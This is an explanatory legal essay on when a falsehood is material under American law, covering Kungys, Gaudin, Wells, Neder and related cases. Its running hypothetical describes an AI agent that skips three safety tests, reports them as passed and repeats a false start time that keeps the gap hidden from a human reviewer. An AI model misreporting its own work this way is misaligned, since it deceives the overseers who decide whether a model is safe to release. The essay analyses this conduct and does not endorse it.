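# When a falsehood counts as material: the natural-tendency test, the demanding standard of Escobar, and AI statements to overseers

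## What materiality means when someone lies to an official

In law, a falsehood is material if it matters to the decision of the person or body that received it. Many American laws against lying to the government require materiality, so a person can lie to an official on purpose and still commit no offence if the lie could not have affected anything the official had to decide. Courts sometimes ask only whether the falsehood could have influenced the decision, and sometimes look at what the official would have done, or did do, on learning the truth. Anyone who writes rules for AI systems that report on their own work has to choose between the same tests.

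Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instruction, to run safety tests on a new model before release. A human reviewer reads the agent's report and decides whether to release the model. The agent skips three of the tests but reports that all of them passed, and the reviewer approves the release. The company has a rule against false reports to reviewers. To show a breach, someone might need to prove only that the report was false and that the agent had the information to know it was. But the team that built the agent might reply that the three tests duplicated others, that the reviewer never read that line, or that the release would have gone ahead anyway. Whether any of these replies is a defence depends on what the rule requires.

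The reviewer in this story is an overseer, meaning a person, body or automated monitor that decides whether an AI system may be trained, released, used or continued. The approval is an oversight decision, meaning a particular choice that an AI system's statement could affect.

### The elements

Laws on falsehood combine a few elements and differ mainly in which ones they leave out. *Falsity* is a mismatch between the statement and the facts. If the agent had written that every test it ran had passed, the sentence would have been true, but a half-truth, because it left out the fact that mattered. *Scienter* is the state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness, that a law requires of the speaker. If faulty software had logged the three tests as complete, the agent's report would have been just as false but innocent. *Materiality* is the statement's connection to the decision, and a knowingly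 false entry about the hour testing began would normally lack it.

The remaining elements concern what happened after the statement. *Reliance* means that the recipient acted on the falsehood because they believed it, so a reviewer who checks the logs and spots the gap has not relied on the report, however important its subject. *Causation*, in its usual "but-for" form, means that the result would not have occurred without the falsehood. A reviewer can rely on a false report without but-for causation if they approve a release because they believe the report but would also have approved it on the true facts. *Loss* is the harm that follows, and a model released on the basis of a false report may harm nobody.

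A private investor who sues for securities fraud has to prove nearly all of these. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation*, a commentary on *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), lists the elements the Court named: a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. Federal prosecutors have to prove less. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that mail, wire and bank fraud require a material falsehood but neither justifiable reliance nor damages, because Congress had prohibited the scheme to defraud, and a scheme can exist before anyone has believed it or lost money by it. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025)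 describes a recent case in which the Court held that a wire fraud scheme need not even aim to cause economic loss.

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code is the general law against lying to the federal government. Anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. The statute requires falsity, scienter and materiality, but not reliance, causation or loss.

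### From any knowing lie to a lie that changed the decision

The possible rules differ in how much the accuser must prove. The least demanding rule counts any knowing lie. Federal law comes close to this for lies to insured banks. The defendants in *United States v. Wells* (1997), Jerry Wells and Kenneth Steele, were officers of a company that leased office copiers and sold banks the income from the leases. Prosecutors charged them with hiding side agreements that left the company to pay for servicing the machines, and with forging their wives' signatures on guaranties. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that the government did not have to prove materiality. The statute covers "any" false statement made for the purpose of influencing the bank and does not mention materiality. Congress wrote it by merging thirteen older provisions, only three of which had required a material falsehood.

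The defendants objected that Congress could not have meant to punish trivial lies with penalties of up to thirty years. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, remarking that false statements made to influence a lender will "virtually always" be material in fact. Because the bank statute covers only lies told for that purpose, it already excludes some of the lies that a materiality requirement would exclude. A rule against every knowing lie, whatever its purpose, would be broader.

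Under the natural-tendency test, a lie is material if it was capable of influencing the decision. The test takes its name from a phrase in *Kungys v. United States* (1988) and governs Section 1001. The Eleventh Circuit's federal appeals decision in *United States v. Boffil-Rivera* (2010) shows how little the test can require. Roberto Boffil-Rivera, a Cuban immigrant, was free on conditions that barred him from possessing firearms. Immigration agents stopped a car he was riding in and found the driver's pistol. Boffil-Rivera wrote a statement denying that he had anything to do with pistols. The agents who questioned him did not yet know that the trunk contained photographs of him holding the same gun, including one with a note on the back claiming the gun was his.

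He argued that the lie was too trivial to have affected the investigation. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed. Possessing a gun would have broken the conditions of his release, so a reasonable juror could find the denial capable of influencing the agents' inquiry. The court upheld the conviction even though the trial judge had thrown out the separate charge of illegally possessing the gun.

The capability test still excludes some relevant statements. The Justice Department's *Materiality*, an archived guidance page for prosecutors, says that a relevant statement relates to the issue, while a material one has some weight in reaching a decision. That weight can be slight and can fall on a side issue. In support, the page quotes *United States v. Weinstock*, a 1956 appeals decision, which described a material statement as one "reasonably likely to influence" the tribunal. Read literally, those words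 require more than capability, but the Justice Department presents them as the same test.

"Reasonably likely" would fit the next rule better, under which a lie counts only if it would probably have influenced the decision. The best-known American relative of this rule is the demanding standard of *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), under which courts look at how the recipient acted or would likely have acted. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives an older definition that also centres on the recipient, and the Supreme Court quoted it in *Neder*. Under that definition, a matter is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that this particular recipient does, even unreasonably. Suppose most reviewers thought the three skipped tests were pointless,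 but the agent had reason to know that its own reviewer always looked for them. The false report would be material under the second half of the definition.

The most demanding rule is an actual-effect test, under which a lie counts only if the decision would have been different without it. American patent law uses a version of this test. A patent holder who deceived the patent office can lose the right to enforce the patent, and in *Therasense* (2011) the federal appeals court for patent cases tightened the conditions. The challenger must now generally show that the office would not have allowed a patent claim if it had known the truth, according to the law firm Finnegan's summary of the ruling. The court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, which counts as material whatever its effect. According to a digest of later cases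 by another firm, Klarquist, the exception does not cover leaving information out.

That exception bears on the skipped tests. Even a court that required an actual effect exempted a class of lies from that requirement. A flat assertion that tests passed when nobody ran them looks more like a false affidavit than an omission. A report that didn't mention the three tests would be an omission, and the exception would not cover it.

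### What each rule takes to prove

Under a rule against any knowing lie, investigators need to examine only the speaker. They compare the agent's report with the test logs and establish what information the agent had when it wrote the report.

The natural-tendency test also requires identifying what the reviewer had to decide and whether test results could bear on that decision. The Justice Department advises prosecutors that the best evidence is to have people who make such decisions testify about the influence the statement might have had. In Boffil-Rivera's case, an agent's account of the release conditions was enough. In the example, a written release policy that makes the test results a condition of approval would probably settle the point without evidence of what the reviewer was thinking.

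Showing that the lie would probably have influenced the decision requires evidence of how this reviewer, or reviewers like this one, behave. If the company had knowingly released earlier models with the same tests missing, that history would count heavily against materiality. Under an actual-effect test, someone also has to reconstruct a decision that was never made. The obvious witness is the reviewer, who has a strong incentive to say afterwards that the truth would have stopped the release. In the patent cases, courts avoid relying on such testimony by deciding for themselves whether a reasonable examiner would have allowed the claim. If the overseer is an automated monitor, an investigator may be able to run it again on a corrected report, which isn't possible with a human reviewer who already knows the outcome.

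The rules differ most when the lie fails. James Brogan, a union officer who had taken cash from a company whose workers his union represented, answered "no" when federal agents at his home asked whether he had. Punch and Jurists' *Brogan v. U.S* recounts that the agents then disclosed that they had evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under Section 1001 in *Brogan v. United States* (1998). The dispute was over whether a bare denial of guilt deserved an exemption, not over materiality, but the case illustrates how a lie can be a crime even when the officials who hear it could contradict it immediately.

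In perjury cases too, false testimony can be material even if the tribunal did not believe it, according to the Justice Department's archived guidance, *Elements Of Perjury*. The Eleventh Circuit went further in the pistol case, stating that a falsehood can be material even if officials ignored it and never read it. The table applies each rule to the skipped tests.

| Rule | The reviewer catches the lie | The reviewer reads the claim but gives it no weight | The reviewer never opens the report |
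|---|---|---|---|
| Any knowing lie | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Capable of influencing the decision | Breach | Breach, if such a claim could sway a reviewer | Breach |
| Would probably have influenced it | Breach, if belief in the lie would probably have changed the outcome | Probably no breach, since the indifference is evidence that the tests did not matter | Depends on whether one imagines the report as read |
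| Did change it | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Under the standard in the bottom row, a more careful reviewer would record fewer breaches, because fewer lies would get through. An agent that lied constantly to a vigilant reviewer would have no recorded breaches. At the other extreme, a rule against any knowing lie would treat a false start time the same as a false safety result, and whoever enforced it would have to separate the two afterwards. The government argued for something like that rule in *Neder*, where it said that intent to deceive should be enough for fraud even if the falsehood could not have influenced its intended victim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because fraud at common law had always required a material falsehood and Congress had given no sign of dropping the requirement.

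Much also depends on which decision the falsehood is supposed to affect. For testimony to a grand jury, the Justice Department notes, potential interference with the jury's line of inquiry is enough. The appeals courts have disagreed about false statements in civil depositions. Some read materiality just as broadly, while the Sixth Circuit has required that the statement tend to affect the outcome of the lawsuit. The same question arises with the skipped tests. If the three tests were redundant, the false claim might have had no bearing on the release itself, but it could still have kept the reviewer from opening the logs. A rule that treats the choice to look further as an oversight decision would count the claim as material.

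### Who can be a defendant

Section 1001 applies to "whoever" makes the false statement. The U.S. Code's *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth* (2022), which sets general rules for reading federal statutes, defines that word to include corporations, firms, partnerships and similar bodies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. The list does not include AI systems. If the company in the example passed the agent's report on to a federal agency, the natural defendants would be the company and its employees, and the prosecutor would have to prove what they knew. In the example as it stands, the reviewer works for a private company, so Section 1001 would not cover the lie even if a human tester had told it.

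Applying these tests to an AI system's own statement is therefore an analogy, unless a law provides otherwise. Materiality applies fairly well, because it depends on the statement, the recipient and the decision, and a false test report can mislead a reviewer whoever or whatever wrote it. Scienter is harder to apply. Jurors could infer Boffil-Rivera's intent from photographs and a handwritten note. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent may be a log showing that it skipped the tests before it wrote the report, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such a log proves knowledge in the sense criminal law requires.

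## Kungys v. United States (1988): a false birth date and the natural-tendency test

The leading statement of the natural-tendency test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kungys v. United States* (1988). The government wanted to revoke the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, a Lithuanian immigrant who had lied about when and where he was born, and the justices had to decide whether the lies were material. Five of the eight justices who took part agreed on the test, but they agreed much less on how to apply it.

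### The lies

Kungys applied for an immigration visa at the American consulate in Stuttgart in January 1947. He swore that he was born on October 4, 1913, in the city of Kaunas. He was actually born on September 21, 1915, in the village of Reistru. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States*, he supported the false details with four falsified documents, one of which described him as a victim of the Gestapo. He got the visa in March 1948 and reached the United States in April. In May he filled out the first form towards becoming a citizen. The federal trial court in New Jersey later found, in *United States v. Kungys* (1983), that on this form he swore to the same false birth details and to a false date and place of marriage. He repeated the birth details in his naturalization petition in October 1953 and became a citizen in February 1954.

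The government sued Kungys in 1982. Its gravest accusation was that he had taken part in the massacres in Kedainiai, the Lithuanian town where he worked in a bank in 1941. In July and August of that year, killers working for the German occupiers shot more than 2,000 civilians there, most of them Jewish. The government relied on three depositions videotaped in the Soviet Union. The trial judge found them inherently unreliable, admitted them only as evidence that the massacres had happened, and ruled that the rest of the evidence did not show that Kungys was involved.

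That left the false statements. Kungys had also concealed that he lived in Kedainiai in 1941 and that he later kept the books for a brush and broom business. But the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court, relied on his false date and place of birth when it ruled against him. By then he admitted misstating both on purpose. He said he first lied to get identity papers from the Nazis, so that he would appear too old for conscription and be safer from reprisals for his work in the Lithuanian resistance. He said he then copied the false details onto his American forms because they matched his papers and he thought they made no difference. The government believed he was trying to distance himself from Kedainiai. Kungys answered that even worse atrocities took place in Kaunas, the city he had falsely named, and that changing his age by two years would hardly have hidden him. His credibility was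 poor. The Justice Department recounts that in a sworn interview in 1981 he dismissed the records of his true birth date as Russian forgeries, then conceded before the interview ended that they were right.

The statute allows the government to revoke citizenship that a person "procured by concealment of a material fact or by willful misrepresentation". The Supreme Court divided this into four requirements: the person misrepresented or concealed a fact, the person did so willfully, the fact was material, and the person procured citizenship as a result. Kungys conceded the first two.

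### The test that the Court replaced

Lower courts had been taking their definition of materiality from the end of Justice Douglas's opinion in *Chaunt v. United States* (1960). Chaunt, an immigrant from Hungary, had answered "no" when a naturalization form asked whether he had ever been arrested. Police in New Haven had arrested him three times in 1929 and 1930, once each for distributing handbills, making a speech on the town green and breaching the peace. The government argued that if he had disclosed the arrests, investigators would have gone to New Haven and might have learned that he had been a district organizer for the Communist Party.

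Douglas thought the chain too tenuous. The arrests were minor and fell outside the five years for which the law required good character. Chaunt had also stated on the same application that he worked for the International Workers' Order, which the government described as controlled by the Communist Party, so an examiner looking into Communist ties already had a better lead than the arrests. Douglas concluded that the government had failed to show either that the hidden facts would have justified denying citizenship or that disclosing them "might have been useful in an investigation possibly leading to" other facts that would have justified it.

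Judges disagreed for the next 28 years about what the second alternative meant. One such dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981). Fedorenko had been an armed guard at the Treblinka death camp and had lied about it to get a visa. The trial judge thought the government had to prove that an investigation would have uncovered disqualifying facts, while the appeals court thought it had to prove only that one might have. Justice Blackmun wrote that the Supreme Court had taken the case mainly to settle this question, but the majority instead decided the case on the ground that serving as a camp guard made Fedorenko ineligible for the visa as a matter of law.

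Three justices explained their own readings anyway. Justice Blackmun relied partly on grammar. Douglas had written that an investigation might "possibly" lead to facts warranting denial, and Blackmun read this to mean that those facts had to exist. Justice White would have required proof that an investigation would have taken place and might have found something. Justice Stevens would have required the government to prove that a disqualifying fact existed and that a truthful answer would more likely than not have prompted inquiries, but he would then have presumed that the inquiries would have succeeded.

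The disagreement was about incentives as much as wording. An applicant who lies avoids an inquiry when the law requires him to prove that he qualifies. If the government discovers the lie decades later, it has to prove that he didn't qualify, using old records and fading memories. White and the appeals court therefore expected a strict test to encourage lying. Blackmun feared that the lenient test would make a lie material whenever it answered a question the government thought worth asking. The 10th Circuit's *United States of America v. Adel Sheshtawy* (1983) pointed out that the lenient test closely resembled one that Justice Clark had proposed in his *Chaunt* dissent and the *Chaunt* majority had not adopted. Clark's test asked only whether the lie had forestalled an investigation that might have defeated the application.

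### Coke, Blackstone and an appeals-court formula

In *Kungys*, Justice Scalia stopped trying to interpret Douglas's sentence. He wrote that neither *Chaunt* nor *Costello v. United States* (1961) had purported to announce a conclusive test. In *Costello*, the Supreme Court had let the government denaturalize a bootlegger who gave his occupation as "real estate". Scalia also pointed out that lawyers had been using the word "material" about lies to officials for centuries.

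Scalia began with Edward Coke, the English jurist whose *Institutes* defined perjury as swearing falsely "in a matter material to the issue, or cause in question". In the eighteenth century, William Blackstone likewise required that the falsehood concern a point material to the dispute and excluded any "trifling collateral circumstance, to which no regard is paid". American statutes on false statements, among them Section 1001, adopted the word "material". Federal appeals courts then settled on a common test, under which a falsehood is material if it had a "natural tendency to influence" the official body's decision or "was capable of influencing" it. Because courts presume that Congress uses established legal terms in their established sense, Scalia gave the word the same meaning in the citizenship statute.

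The old authorities show that perjury law had long disregarded trivial falsehoods. But Coke and Blackstone asked whether the falsehood bore on the question in dispute, and the passages Scalia quoted do not mention tendencies or capability. He cited appeals decisions from 1956 and 1987 for that wording. The earlier one, *Weinstock*, used the phrase "reasonably likely to influence". Scalia then ruled out reading that phrase as requiring probability.

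Stevens disagreed with Scalia about most of the case, but he also accepted that a lie is material if it is capable of influencing the decision. He compared denaturalization to exile and argued that it required a stricter application of that test than an ordinary false-statement case. Scalia thought the two kinds of case did not differ enough, in either the purpose of the materiality requirement or the gravity of the consequences, to justify a separate standard.

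### The four pairs of probabilities

The dispute in *Fedorenko* was about the chance that a truthful answer would have led to an investigation and the chance that the investigation would have found something disqualifying. Scalia wrote that if the real question is natural tendency, it makes little difference whether these chances are 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, 51% and 51%, or even 30% and 30%. He did not multiply the two figures. If the second is the chance of a discovery once an investigation is under way, their product is the overall chance that the truth would have exposed a disqualifying fact.

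| Chance of an investigation | Chance that it finds something | Chance of both | Investigation more likely than not? | Discovery more likely than not, once investigators look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 51% | 51% | about 26% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | No | No |

In every row, an applicant who told the truth would most likely have become a citizen anyway, so a rule that required the lie to have probably changed the outcome would excuse all four applicants. The chance that the lie changed the outcome is the same in the first two rows, but a rule based only on whether an investigation was likely would cover the first applicant and excuse the second. In the third row, each step is more likely than not, yet there is almost a three-in-four chance that the lie changed nothing. In the last row, neither step is likely, and the chance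 of both happening is about one in eleven.

Scalia rejected both cut-offs. He wrote that materiality had never required a lie to be more likely than not to produce a wrong decision, or even to prevent an investigation. So none of the four results settles whether a lie is material, whether the chance is 26% or 9%. He gave no minimum percentage, and he did not say that all four lies would count. He said a court should ask whether the lie was "predictably capable of affecting" the official decision. That decision was whether the applicant met the requirements for citizenship, so the lie had to have a natural tendency to make him look qualified.

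The government still had to prove this tendency by "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence, even though the tendency itself might be only a modest chance of affecting the decision. In the example of the AI agent that reported skipped safety tests as passed, suppose company records covering hundreds of earlier reports show that a reviewer who learns of skipped tests opens the logs one time in five, and always stops the release after doing so. Those records would be strong evidence of a 20% chance that the truth would have stopped the release. The false report would not be material under a rule based on what would probably have happened, but it could be under the natural-tendency test.

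The natural-tendency test is so general that it gives a judge less guidance than a percentage would. Scalia replied that the judgment "does not lend itself to mechanical resolution" and that judges were used to the formula and had many precedents to consult. He expected it to produce more uniform results than *Chaunt* had. He also treated materiality as a question of law, so the Supreme Court could apply the test itself. Seven years later, in *United States v. Gaudin*, the Court gave the question to juries in criminal cases.

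### Why the birth date was not enough

Scalia concluded that the government had failed the test, even though the percentages make it look easy to pass. Nobody had suggested that being born in Kaunas in 1913 rather than Reistru in 1915 made a person better qualified for citizenship. The lie could still have been material if the true date and place "would predictably have disclosed other facts relevant to his qualifications", but Scalia found that the government had not shown they would have.

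The Third Circuit had reasoned differently. In its view, if Kungys had told the truth in his citizenship application, his answers would have contradicted his visa papers. Officials would have noticed and either refused him or opened an investigation that would probably have ended in refusal. Seymour Finger, a vice consul in Stuttgart in 1947, testified that discrepancies between a visa application and its supporting documents would certainly have led to an investigation.

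Scalia doubted that events would have gone this way once Kungys explained himself, but said that even a high probability would not have been enough. The statute refers to a material fact, so a court has to ask what officials would have done if they had known the true date and place of birth, not what they would have done on discovering an earlier lie. Otherwise, he argued, a lie that was immaterial in both the visa and citizenship proceedings would become material "simply because it is repeated in both".

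White thought this unrealistic. He wrote in dissent that the fact that someone has lied can also be important. An official who learns the true birth date and sees that it does not match the file learns both the date and that the person lied, and White thought a court should consider both. Justice O'Connor agreed with him that the birth-date lie was material. Both had accepted the natural-tendency test, so they disagreed with Scalia about what a court should consider when applying it.

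Scalia's reading fits the words of the statute, and it prevents the government from turning a harmless error into a serious one by asking for the same detail twice. White's reading is closer to how investigators behave. Suppose the AI agent gives the same false starting time for its tests in two successive reports. The time has no bearing on whether the model is safe to release. But a correct time in the second report would have contradicted the first, and a reviewer who noticed the mismatch might have opened the logs and found the skipped tests. Under Scalia's reading, the second false time is immaterial because the true time by itself would have revealed nothing important, but under White's it could be material because it kept the first lie hidden.

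Scalia also declined to count the original visa lie. The government argued that the visa had made Kungys a lawful resident, which was a condition of citizenship, so lying to get the visa had helped procure his citizenship. Scalia answered that by that reasoning the statute would also cover a lie that got an immigrant a free place in a reading course, since literacy in English was another condition. White called the comparison foolish because the law required *lawful* admission to the country but set no rule for how an applicant learned to read. Scalia conceded that covering visa lies would not be foolish as policy, but he did not think the text allowed it.

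Only Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Brennan joined this part of Scalia's opinion. Stevens, joined by Justices Marshall and Blackmun, agreed that the ruling against Kungys could not stand, but for a different reason. Six justices therefore voted to set aside the Third Circuit's decision, but the five who had adopted Scalia's account of the test disagreed about the birth-date lie. Three thought the government had failed to prove it material, and two thought it was material.

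### Does the lie have to have worked?

The fourth requirement was that Kungys had "procured" his citizenship by the lie. He argued that this meant but-for causation, so the government had to prove it would have turned him down if he had told the truth. Scalia gave three reasons for rejecting this argument.

First, requiring proof that a lie had distorted the decision would make the materiality requirement redundant, because there would be no reason to also require proof that the lie tended to distort it. Second, the government would need clear and convincing evidence of what an official would have decided many years earlier, and Scalia could not believe that Congress had intended such a burden. Third, another clause of the same statute already lets the government revoke citizenship that was "illegally procured". In *Fedorenko*, the U.S. Supreme Court had held that anyone who failed to meet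 a legal requirement for citizenship could lose it under that clause, whether or not they had lied. If the misrepresentation clause also required proof that the person was unqualified, it would add nothing, and a citizen who had lied could lose citizenship, in Scalia's words, "but only for a reason other than lying".

But the word "procured" had to mean something, and he gave it effect through a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that a court draws unless the other side disproves it. The government first proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the person willfully told a material lie in the naturalization proceeding. The court then presumes that the person was not qualified. To defeat the presumption, the citizen needs to show only that he more likely than not met the requirement to which the lie related.

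This rule falls somewhere between requiring that a lie could have changed the decision and requiring that it did. A lie is material if it has a tendency to mislead, but the person who told it can escape the consequences by proving that they would have qualified on the true facts. A similar rule for the skipped tests would presume the model unfit for release unless its developers showed that it would have passed all three.

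Brennan joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately to add a condition. He would let the presumption arise only if the government produced enough evidence for a "fair inference" that a disqualifying fact had actually existed. He thought citizenship was too valuable to lose on the mere possibility of such a fact. Brennan saw nothing in Scalia's opinion that conflicted with this condition, but it matters because, apart from him, only Scalia and Rehnquist supported the presumption.

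Stevens wanted actual proof of a disqualifying fact. He reasoned that a decision on citizenship is objective, because the applicant either has the qualifications or does not, so a lie is capable of influencing it only if the lie conceals a disqualifying fact or hinders its discovery. He also read "procured" to require that the government had relied on the lie. To show how this differs from materiality, he imagined an applicant who truthfully states that she has lived in the country for the required number of years, and falsely adds that she is the widow of an American serviceman, which would qualify her by another route. The lie about the husband is capable of influencing the decision, but if the government grants her citizenship because of her years of residence, the lie did not procure it.

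Scalia attacked this position with a hypothetical about an applicant who denied having been an SS officer at the Dachau concentration camp. He wrote that under Stevens's view, proving the lie would not be enough, and the government would have to prove war crimes even though evidence had been disappearing for forty years. Stevens replied that clear proof of an official post at Dachau would itself establish bad moral character and disqualify the applicant. He answered the redundancy objection by arguing that the "illegally procured" clause did not cover trivial failures, such as applying a day too early. He added that a willful lie about such a failure could still fall under the misrepresentation clause if the truth would have led to a refusal. Scalia found no exception for trivial failures in *Fedorenko*, which had required strict compliance with every condition.

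Scalia argued that the government should not have to reconstruct an old decision after evidence has been lost, but under his presumption the citizen must prove, from the same incomplete record, that he met a requirement decades ago. Stevens objected that the citizen might have to disprove every disqualifying fact an investigation could have turned up. Scalia answered that the citizen had to address only the requirement to which the lie related. Even then, the person who told the lie bears the risk that the evidence is gone. In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court required a closer causal link in criminal cases about unlawful naturalization. The Insightful Immigration Blog describes this as a higher standard than materiality under *Kungys*.

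The parts of Scalia's opinion do not carry equal authority, because different groups of justices joined them. Justice Kennedy did not take part.

| Point | Votes for it | Majority of the eight? |
|---|---|---|
| The natural-tendency test, including the passage on probabilities | Scalia, Rehnquist, Brennan, White, O'Connor | Yes |
| The government did not show that the birth-date lie was material, and the visa lie does not count | Scalia, Rehnquist, Brennan | No |
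| No but-for causation; a rebuttable presumption instead | Scalia, Rehnquist, Brennan | No |
| The "false testimony" clause has no materiality requirement | Scalia, Rehnquist, Brennan, White, O'Connor | Yes |

### False testimony that counts even if immaterial

The last row concerns the government's other argument. An applicant for citizenship must have good moral character, and a separate clause rules out anyone who "has given false testimony for the purpose of obtaining any benefits" under the immigration laws. The Third Circuit had assumed that the false testimony must be material. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "even the most immaterial of lies" counts if the applicant told it to get an immigration or naturalization benefit.

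Scalia explained the difference by the purpose of each clause. The misrepresentation clause keeps false information out of the citizenship decision, so it makes sense to ask whether the information could have affected that decision. The testimony clause identifies people of bad character, and a willingness to deceive reveals something about character even when the deception is immaterial. Liability under the bank statute in *Wells* also depends on the speaker's purpose.

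Three limits make the clause less harsh than it sounds. It covers only oral statements under oath, which excludes forged papers and unsworn answers. It does not cover concealment. And the speaker must have lied to get the benefit, so a lie told out of embarrassment, fear or a wish for privacy does not count. Scalia added that the government would seldom be able to prove that someone told an immaterial lie to get a benefit, since a person seeking a benefit would usually tell a lie that could help obtain it.

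Stevens quoted two examples from the oral argument that show that a lie's purpose and its materiality are separate questions. In one justice's example, an officer at Ellis Island cannot spell an immigrant's name, Salvator, and proposes "Sam". The man agrees, to speed things up. The government's lawyer accepted that this would be a falsehood told to facilitate entry, although the name made no difference to whether the man could come in. In the lawyer's own example, a man's age is crucial to his immigration case, but he lies about it to the official because his wife is sitting beside him and he has lied to her about it throughout their marriage. That lie is willful and material, but it does not show bad character under the clause, because he did not tell it to obtain a benefit.

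Stevens thought the Salvator example showed what was wrong with the majority's reading. He wrote that it would put many ordinary Americans at risk of losing their citizenship over falsehoods that reveal nothing about moral character. He would have required the false testimony to be material and to have actually obtained a benefit, partly because states of mind are hard to prove. White thought the majority should have gone further and revoked Kungys's citizenship. For him it was enough that Kungys had sworn in person before a naturalization examiner that his forms were true, and had repeated his lies for years. The Supreme Court instead sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether his false statements amounted to "testimony" and whether he had made them to obtain a benefit.

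## United States v. Gaudin (1995): inflated appraisals and false statements to federal agencies

*Kungys*, the source of the natural-tendency test, was a civil citizenship case tried without a jury. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a criminal prosecution under Section 1001, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the judge or the jury should apply the same test. To answer, the justices broke materiality down into three questions. Appeals courts have since overturned convictions on the basis of one of them, what the agency was trying to decide.

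### The houses and the forms

Michael Gaudin bought and renovated rental houses during the recession of 1981–82, when demand for property was weak. In *United States of America v. Michael E. Gaudin*, Judge Hug (1994) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Gaudin asked friends and relatives to buy houses from him with mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). He promised to buy each house back at a $1,000 profit to the buyer, and usually did. According to Justice Scalia's opinion in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), Gaudin obtained inflated appraisals and took over the mortgages when he bought the houses back. Twenty-nine of the ventures went into default.

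The government called the friends and relatives "strawbuyers", people who stood in for Gaudin so that he could get FHA loans for himself. Prosecutors charged him mainly with lying on the forms, not with fraud for using strawbuyers. A few counts concerned a form on which he had knowingly overstated the value of a house. Forty others concerned the settlement form for the sale, particularly line 303, which shows the cash the buyer owes or receives at closing. Gaudin's forms showed the buyers paying or receiving this money when he was paying or receiving it himself. Most of the sums were small, from $31 to several hundred dollars.

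The value of the house that secures a loan obviously matters to the insurer, but the importance of line 303 is less clear. Hug thought the form was badly designed for catching stand-in buyers and questioned whether FHA officials gave that line "any attention at all" when they decided to insure a loan. At trial, officials testified that the information was important. The trial judge then told the jurors that materiality was for the court to decide and that the statements were material, and the jury convicted Gaudin. The Ninth Circuit overturned the false-statement convictions because the jury should have decided materiality, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed.

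### Three questions

The Constitution entitles a criminal defendant to have a jury find every element of the crime, and the government conceded that materiality was an element. It argued that judges should decide materiality all the same, because it is a question of law. Scalia answered by setting out what has to be found:

1. What statement did the defendant make?
2. What decision was the agency trying to make?
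3. Was the statement material to that decision?

What statement was made and what decision the agency was making are questions of historical fact. Deciding whether the statement was material to the decision requires applying a legal standard to those facts, and the government wanted the judge to do that. Scalia gave two reasons for leaving it to the jury. First, juries normally apply legal standards to facts, and an earlier securities case had said that they were especially suited to judging materiality, because it depends on what a reasonable decision-maker would infer from the information. Second, if juries had only ever found bare facts, there would be many recorded cases in which they reported their findings and left the judge to pronounce the defendant guilty or not guilty, but Scalia knew of none.

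The government also argued that judges had traditionally decided materiality in perjury cases. Scalia found the practice neither as old nor as uniform as the government suggested. English judges disagreed about it in the nineteenth century, until Parliament gave the question to judges in 1911. An American treatise of 1881 reported that the authorities were "about equally divided". The Supreme Court had said in *Sinclair v. United States* (1929) that materiality in perjury was for the judge, but Scalia rejected its reasoning.

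The oral argument exposed an uncertainty in the materiality test. In the Supreme Court's transcript, *United States v. Michael E. Gaudin* (1995), the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, argued that materiality depends on an agency's policies and that no single official should be able to dictate what information the government values. Justice Souter thought this could mean asking either how the agency actually treats such information or what a reasonable official with the same responsibilities would do with it. Dreeben accepted the second. The two approaches could lead to different results for line 303. If nobody at the FHA ever looked at that line, a false entry there could hardly have affected what the agency did, but a reasonable official might still want to know who was paying.

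Another justice said that, if they had been the trial judge, they "wouldn't have had the slightest idea of how these forms worked" without hearing testimony. This was a practical argument for leaving materiality to the jury, since a question a judge can answer only by hearing witnesses looks like a question of fact. Dreeben worried that juries in different places would disagree about the same form. A justice replied that this was an argument against the whole jury system.

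The parties in *Gaudin* had already agreed to use the definition of materiality from *Kungys*, as the Justice Department notes in its guidance, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider whether a criminal case called for a stricter one. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote separately that the government's concessions had made the case easier. He thought it far from obvious that every offence under Section 1001 required materiality. Congress settled that question in 1996 by writing the requirement into each clause of the statute.

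After *Gaudin*, prosecutors have to convince a jury of materiality beyond a reasonable doubt, but the test itself is no stricter.

### Lies that failed

Xian Hua Chen applied for asylum on November 27, 2000. Applicants must file within a year of entering the United States, and Chen stated that he had arrived in Guam on September 28 of that year as a crewman on a fishing boat. He later gave an immigration agent the boat's name, but no such boat had ever arrived in Guam. The government also had a receipt dated September 26, two days before Chen said he landed, for a payment to an immigration lawyer in Guam.

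The evidence did not show when Chen had really arrived. If he had entered within the year, the true date would also have met the deadline, so he argued that the government had to prove he had missed it. Chief Judge Schroeder (2003), in *United States of America v. Xian Hua Chen*, rejected this as the but-for argument that had already failed in *Kungys*. A claim to have entered two months before applying naturally leads an official to conclude that the applicant met the deadline, and the government did not have to show that the claim had misled anyone. The story about the boat was material to a separate matter, the agent's investigation of immigrant smuggling, which false details could have affected.

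Unlike Kungys's birth date, Chen's date of entry directly affected whether he qualified, so the Ninth Circuit did not need to ask what else officials might have discovered if they had known the true date.

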